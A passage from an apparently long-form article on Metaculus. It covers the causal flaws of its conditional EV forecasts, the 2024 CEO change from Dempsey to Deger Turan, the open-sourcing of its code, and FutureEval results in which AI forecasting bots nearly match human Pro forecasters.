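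The direction of the bias isn't always obvious. Metaculus' *Conditional on the number of public charging stations, what will be the* (2023) produced medians of 52.6% and 41.5%. Some of that gap may reflect reverse causation, because companies build chargers where people already own electric cars. In Metaculus' *Conditional on gas prices, what will be the percent of light vehicles*, 16 people gave a median of 41.4% if petrol cost more than $3.30 and 31.1% if it didn't. Here reverse causation could hide part of the effect of petrol prices, since widespread electric driving would reduce demand for petrol and so lower its price.

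The forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. Metaculus' *Conditional on the change in the transition metal index, what will be* (2023) gave medians of 34.3% and 36.5% for the same 2030 share, depending on metal prices. If the two conditions cover every possibility, the forecasters' overall median must lie between those figures. By the same reasoning, the medians from the charging question imply a figure between 41.5% and 52.6%, which no single set of beliefs can reconcile with the first range. Different people may have answered the questions at different times, so nobody need have contradicted themselves. But a gap of at least five points is too large for comparing policies whose effects may be no bigger than that.

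The organisers knew about the causal problem. Metaculus' *Climate Tipping Points* (2023) set aside half of the $5,000 prize fund for comments on the second round, which contained the conditional questions. Judges were to favour comments that estimated how far common causes or reverse causality had affected a forecast. This was sensible, but any such estimates went into the comments, not the aggregate that a policymaker would look at first. Comments were also scarce. The petrol question drew one, and the mandates question had none when its ten forecasters had produced those medians. The second round also lacked the month-long hidden period.

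Others have defended conditional forecasts better than Dempsey did. In a later essay, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight said people should make more of them, but treat them like observational statistics and view them sceptically, as one piece of evidence. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long promoted using prediction markets to make decisions, replied that the most profitable conditional estimate is also the one a decision maker should want.

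Hanson's reply works best when the decision is about to be made and the forecasters know as much as the person making it, because the choice then reveals little about anything else. It works badly for state mandates that might arrive at any time before 2030. Dynomight's other remedies include making some decisions at random, which guarantees a causal answer but is a lot to ask of a government. Conditional forecasts can show policymakers which factors forecasters think matter, but they don't make the value of a policy "unmistakably clear".

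The tournament, which is still running, produced 44 questions. Its accuracy prizes cover questions that resolve before 1 March 2027. One early result came from the Metaculus question *What will be the percent of light vehicles sold in California*. The median forecast for 2023 was 21.2%, with a middle range of 18.6% to 24.0%. The actual share was 25%, so the forecasters were somewhat too pessimistic.

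They may have been too optimistic about the country as a whole. The US share was 9.41% in 2023 and 9.87% in 2024, according to figures listed alongside RyanBeck's *What will be the share of global light vehicles sold* (2023). Even the lowest conditional median, 29.3%, would require that share to triple in six years, and Congress has since ended the tax credits. The 2030 questions won't resolve until 2031. Neither Metaculus nor FAS appears to have published a report on the results, and there is no public evidence that the forecasts changed a policy.

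## The 2024 change of chief executive and her later roles

On 18 April 2024, after nearly four years as chief executive, Dempsey named her successor in a post called "Announcing Deger Turan as the new CEO of Metaculus".

Turan came from the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit. According to Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan*, he was its first president and chief executive, raised its money, built its team and developed Talk to the City, a platform meant to help under-resourced communities communicate with the officials who serve them. Unlike Dempsey, he had already run a forecasting business, Cerebra Technologies, which he founded before his time at the institute. FAS's *Vehbi Deger Turan* describes the company as forecasting changes in public opinion and demand among 300 million people, for governments, hedge funds and international retailers.

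### Board and advisory roles

An undated profile on me.sh, a networking site, gives Dempsey's title as "Board Member & Special Advisor" at Metaculus. It places her time as chief executive in the past, so it probably dates from after the handover. No page from Metaculus confirms that she held this role or for how long, though departing chief executives often stay on in such roles. The profile is also a poor source, since it is mostly generic praise and seems to have been compiled, perhaps automatically, from her other profiles.

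The same profile lists her as a board member of the Effective Institutions Project, but no other source for that post has turned up. InfluenceWatch's *Effective Institutions Project*, an entry in a conservative-run directory of advocacy groups, describes the project as a working group of academics, businesses, philanthropies and policymakers who want institutions to make better decisions. It began in 2021 and was formerly called the Improving Institutional Decision-Making Working Group. It works with funders including Open Philanthropy, which was also Metaculus's main source of grants. The board role is plausible because she had spent four years promoting forecasts to policymakers, but both of her listed roles should count as unconfirmed.

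Other profiles are out of date. In November 2025, 19 months after the handover, her page on the Interledger Community site still gave her job as "CEO at Metaculus", and The Org lists her in the same post. People rarely correct old profiles, so a recent copy of a page doesn't show that the job listed is current. *Vehbi Deger Turan (Deger)*, a mentor page from the AI safety research programme MATS, also lists Turan as president of the AI Objectives Institute at the top, but says further down that he held that post before Metaculus.

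There is no record of a talk, article or new company by Dempsey from 2025 or 2026. She may have been working privately or in a role with little public trace. Events at Metaculus after she left are much better documented.

### Opening the code

Turan made his first big announcement on 5 June 2024, seven weeks after the handover. He said that Metaculus would go open source, meaning that anyone could read, reuse and propose changes to the site's code (Turan, 2024). He wanted outside developers to add features, researchers to use Metaculus's data to test new ways of combining forecasts, and non-profits to build internal forecasting systems. The company might still keep some products for business customers proprietary, because it needed revenue.

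Opening the code built partly on work done under Dempsey. Turan wrote that before joining he had wondered why the code wasn't already open, and then found that the idea was under discussion. The worries were about security, the state of the code, and the chance that some forecasters would find ways to game the system. He was now confident partly because the new scoring system, introduced in late 2023 while Dempsey was still in charge, had run for some time without trouble.

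A commenter from QURI, a group that makes open-source tools for estimation and forecasting, welcomed the decision but doubted that many people would reuse the code. QURI's own web apps were open, and the commenter didn't know of anyone who had copied one and run it. Metaculus would probably be even harder to reuse, because its parts weren't built to work separately.

Metaculus rewrote its whole site before releasing the code as open source, and Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus announced both changes on 7 October 2024 (*A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source*). The old code dated from the site's early years, and the company cut or simplified some less-used features in the rewrite. By February 2025, Metaculus (2025) reported that a third of its code contributors came from outside the company and that a dozen organisations had copied the code. This answers part of the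 QURI objection, but making a copy takes one click, and Metaculus mentioned only "inquiries" about running independent versions of the site.

In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, Chevalier also set out what the company thought would make forecasts useful. He wrote that forecasting should lead to smarter decisions, but that "no one knows the best way to do it". Forecasts had to be trustworthy, and people had to be able to interpret them, since newcomers do not know what to do with a forecast of 75%. A definite answer to the question also had to be capable of changing someone's mind, which meant working closely with the people who wanted the answer. Dempsey had shared the goal of smarter decisions but had been much surer that publishing good numbers would achieve it.

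### Institutions and crowds

Much of what Metaculus did next continued work from Dempsey's years. Eight of its Pro Forecasters, the paid team it had set up in 2022, supplied the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with forecasts and detailed analysis on respiratory diseases and avian flu. According to Metaculus, the CDC's 2024–2025 respiratory disease season outlook was the first to include aggregate probability estimates. Dempsey and her co-authors had asked for something close to this in Scientific American in 2020. The CDC's use of the estimates does not show that any hospital or official acted on them.

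Metaculus also continued its work on conditional forecasts. Before the 2024 US presidential election, it ran a project on the consequences of each candidate's victory, and forecasters gave very different probabilities of Russian territorial gains in Ukraine depending on who won. An election suits the method better than the climate tournament's state mandates did, because its date is fixed and close, but some of the difference could still have come from common causes, such as war news that also influenced American voters.

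In early 2025 more than 17,000 people from over 100 countries registered for a forecasting contest that Metaculus ran with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, more than ten times the previous year's number. The contest offered $25,000 in prizes, and the first one had led to several job offers, so the figure reflects interest in working at Bridgewater as well as in forecasting. A separate contest with the blogger Scott Alexander drew over 3,000 forecasters, double the year before.

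Metaculus also kept asking forecasting questions about AI, the only focus area for which Dempsey had created a team (Dempsey, 2022). One experiment was an index of how ready the world is for artificial general intelligence. "Readiness" is too vague for a single question, so the index combines forecasts on many narrower ones. Each question has a weight and a direction, which determines whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the index.

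In late 2026 Metaculus (2026) still calls itself a public benefit corporation, which it became under Dempsey. It offers hosted tournaments, private versions of the platform and access to the Pro Forecasters. Its current seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 with $5,000 in prizes, and the pool grows by $2,500 if the Community Prediction beats guest forecaster Kiko Llaneras, a Spanish journalist. A tournament for AI bots earlier in the year had a $50,000 pool, which suggests that the company's focus has moved toward AI forecasting.

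### Bots against the Pros

Dempsey's AI team was set up to forecast AI progress. In the third quarter of 2024, a few months after she left, Metaculus started the AI Forecasting Benchmark to test how well AI could forecast. It renamed the series FutureEval in 2026. Developers enter bots that search for news, pass it to a language model and submit a probability without human help. Metaculus then compares the best bots with a team of its Pros.

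Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half before the question closed and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

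For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(b / p)

Here b is the bot team's probability and p is the Pro team's. If the Pros gave 80% to something that happened and the bots gave 70%, the bots score about −13. Zero means that the teams did equally well. These are the bot team's average scores so far, including those from the latest tournament, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December:

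| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros' lead over the bots had almost disappeared by 2026. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. With around a hundred questions a season, this result can't show that the teams were exactly equal. Individual Pros still did well in the summer: four beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

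The bot results also bear on Dempsey's explanation that crowds forecast well because independent errors cancel out. In the spring, Metaculus found that combining a few bots' forecasts helped. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many more bots made the results worse in the summer, when a team of all 274 scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

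Weak forecasters seem to be the main reason, but the bots' errors are probably not very independent either. Nine of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered a survey after the spring tournament had used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Dempsey's other safeguard, giving more weight to forecasters with good records, looks more useful here than on the main site, where it had barely improved the aggregate. Choosing bots by their record made a difference of almost 12 points, probably because the bots include many more poor forecasters than the human crowd does, so excluding the worst ones helps more.

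Open contests show the same convergence. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, called the two sides a statistical dead heat, since luck plays a large part in any one contest. Robert de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621. AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in the subject, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

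AI forecasters now compete with the kind of platform Dempsey ran. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argued in November that anyone who wanted a top-quality forecast used to have two inconvenient choices. They could hire a team of expert forecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and took several weeks, or look for an answer on a prediction market or Metaculus, which cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. An AI forecaster can take on almost any question. Some of the competition may have come from former leaders of Metaculus. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, they founded FutureSearch, one of the AI forecasting startups that Alexander names. Metaculus could still be useful, because somebody has to write precise questions, decide what happened and keep score so that people know which AI forecasters to trust.

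The first open problem on Alexander's list is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, the type Dempsey had hoped would help public policy most. More accurate bots would not by themselves solve the causal problem seen in the climate tournament, because the scoring gives them the same incentives it gives people.
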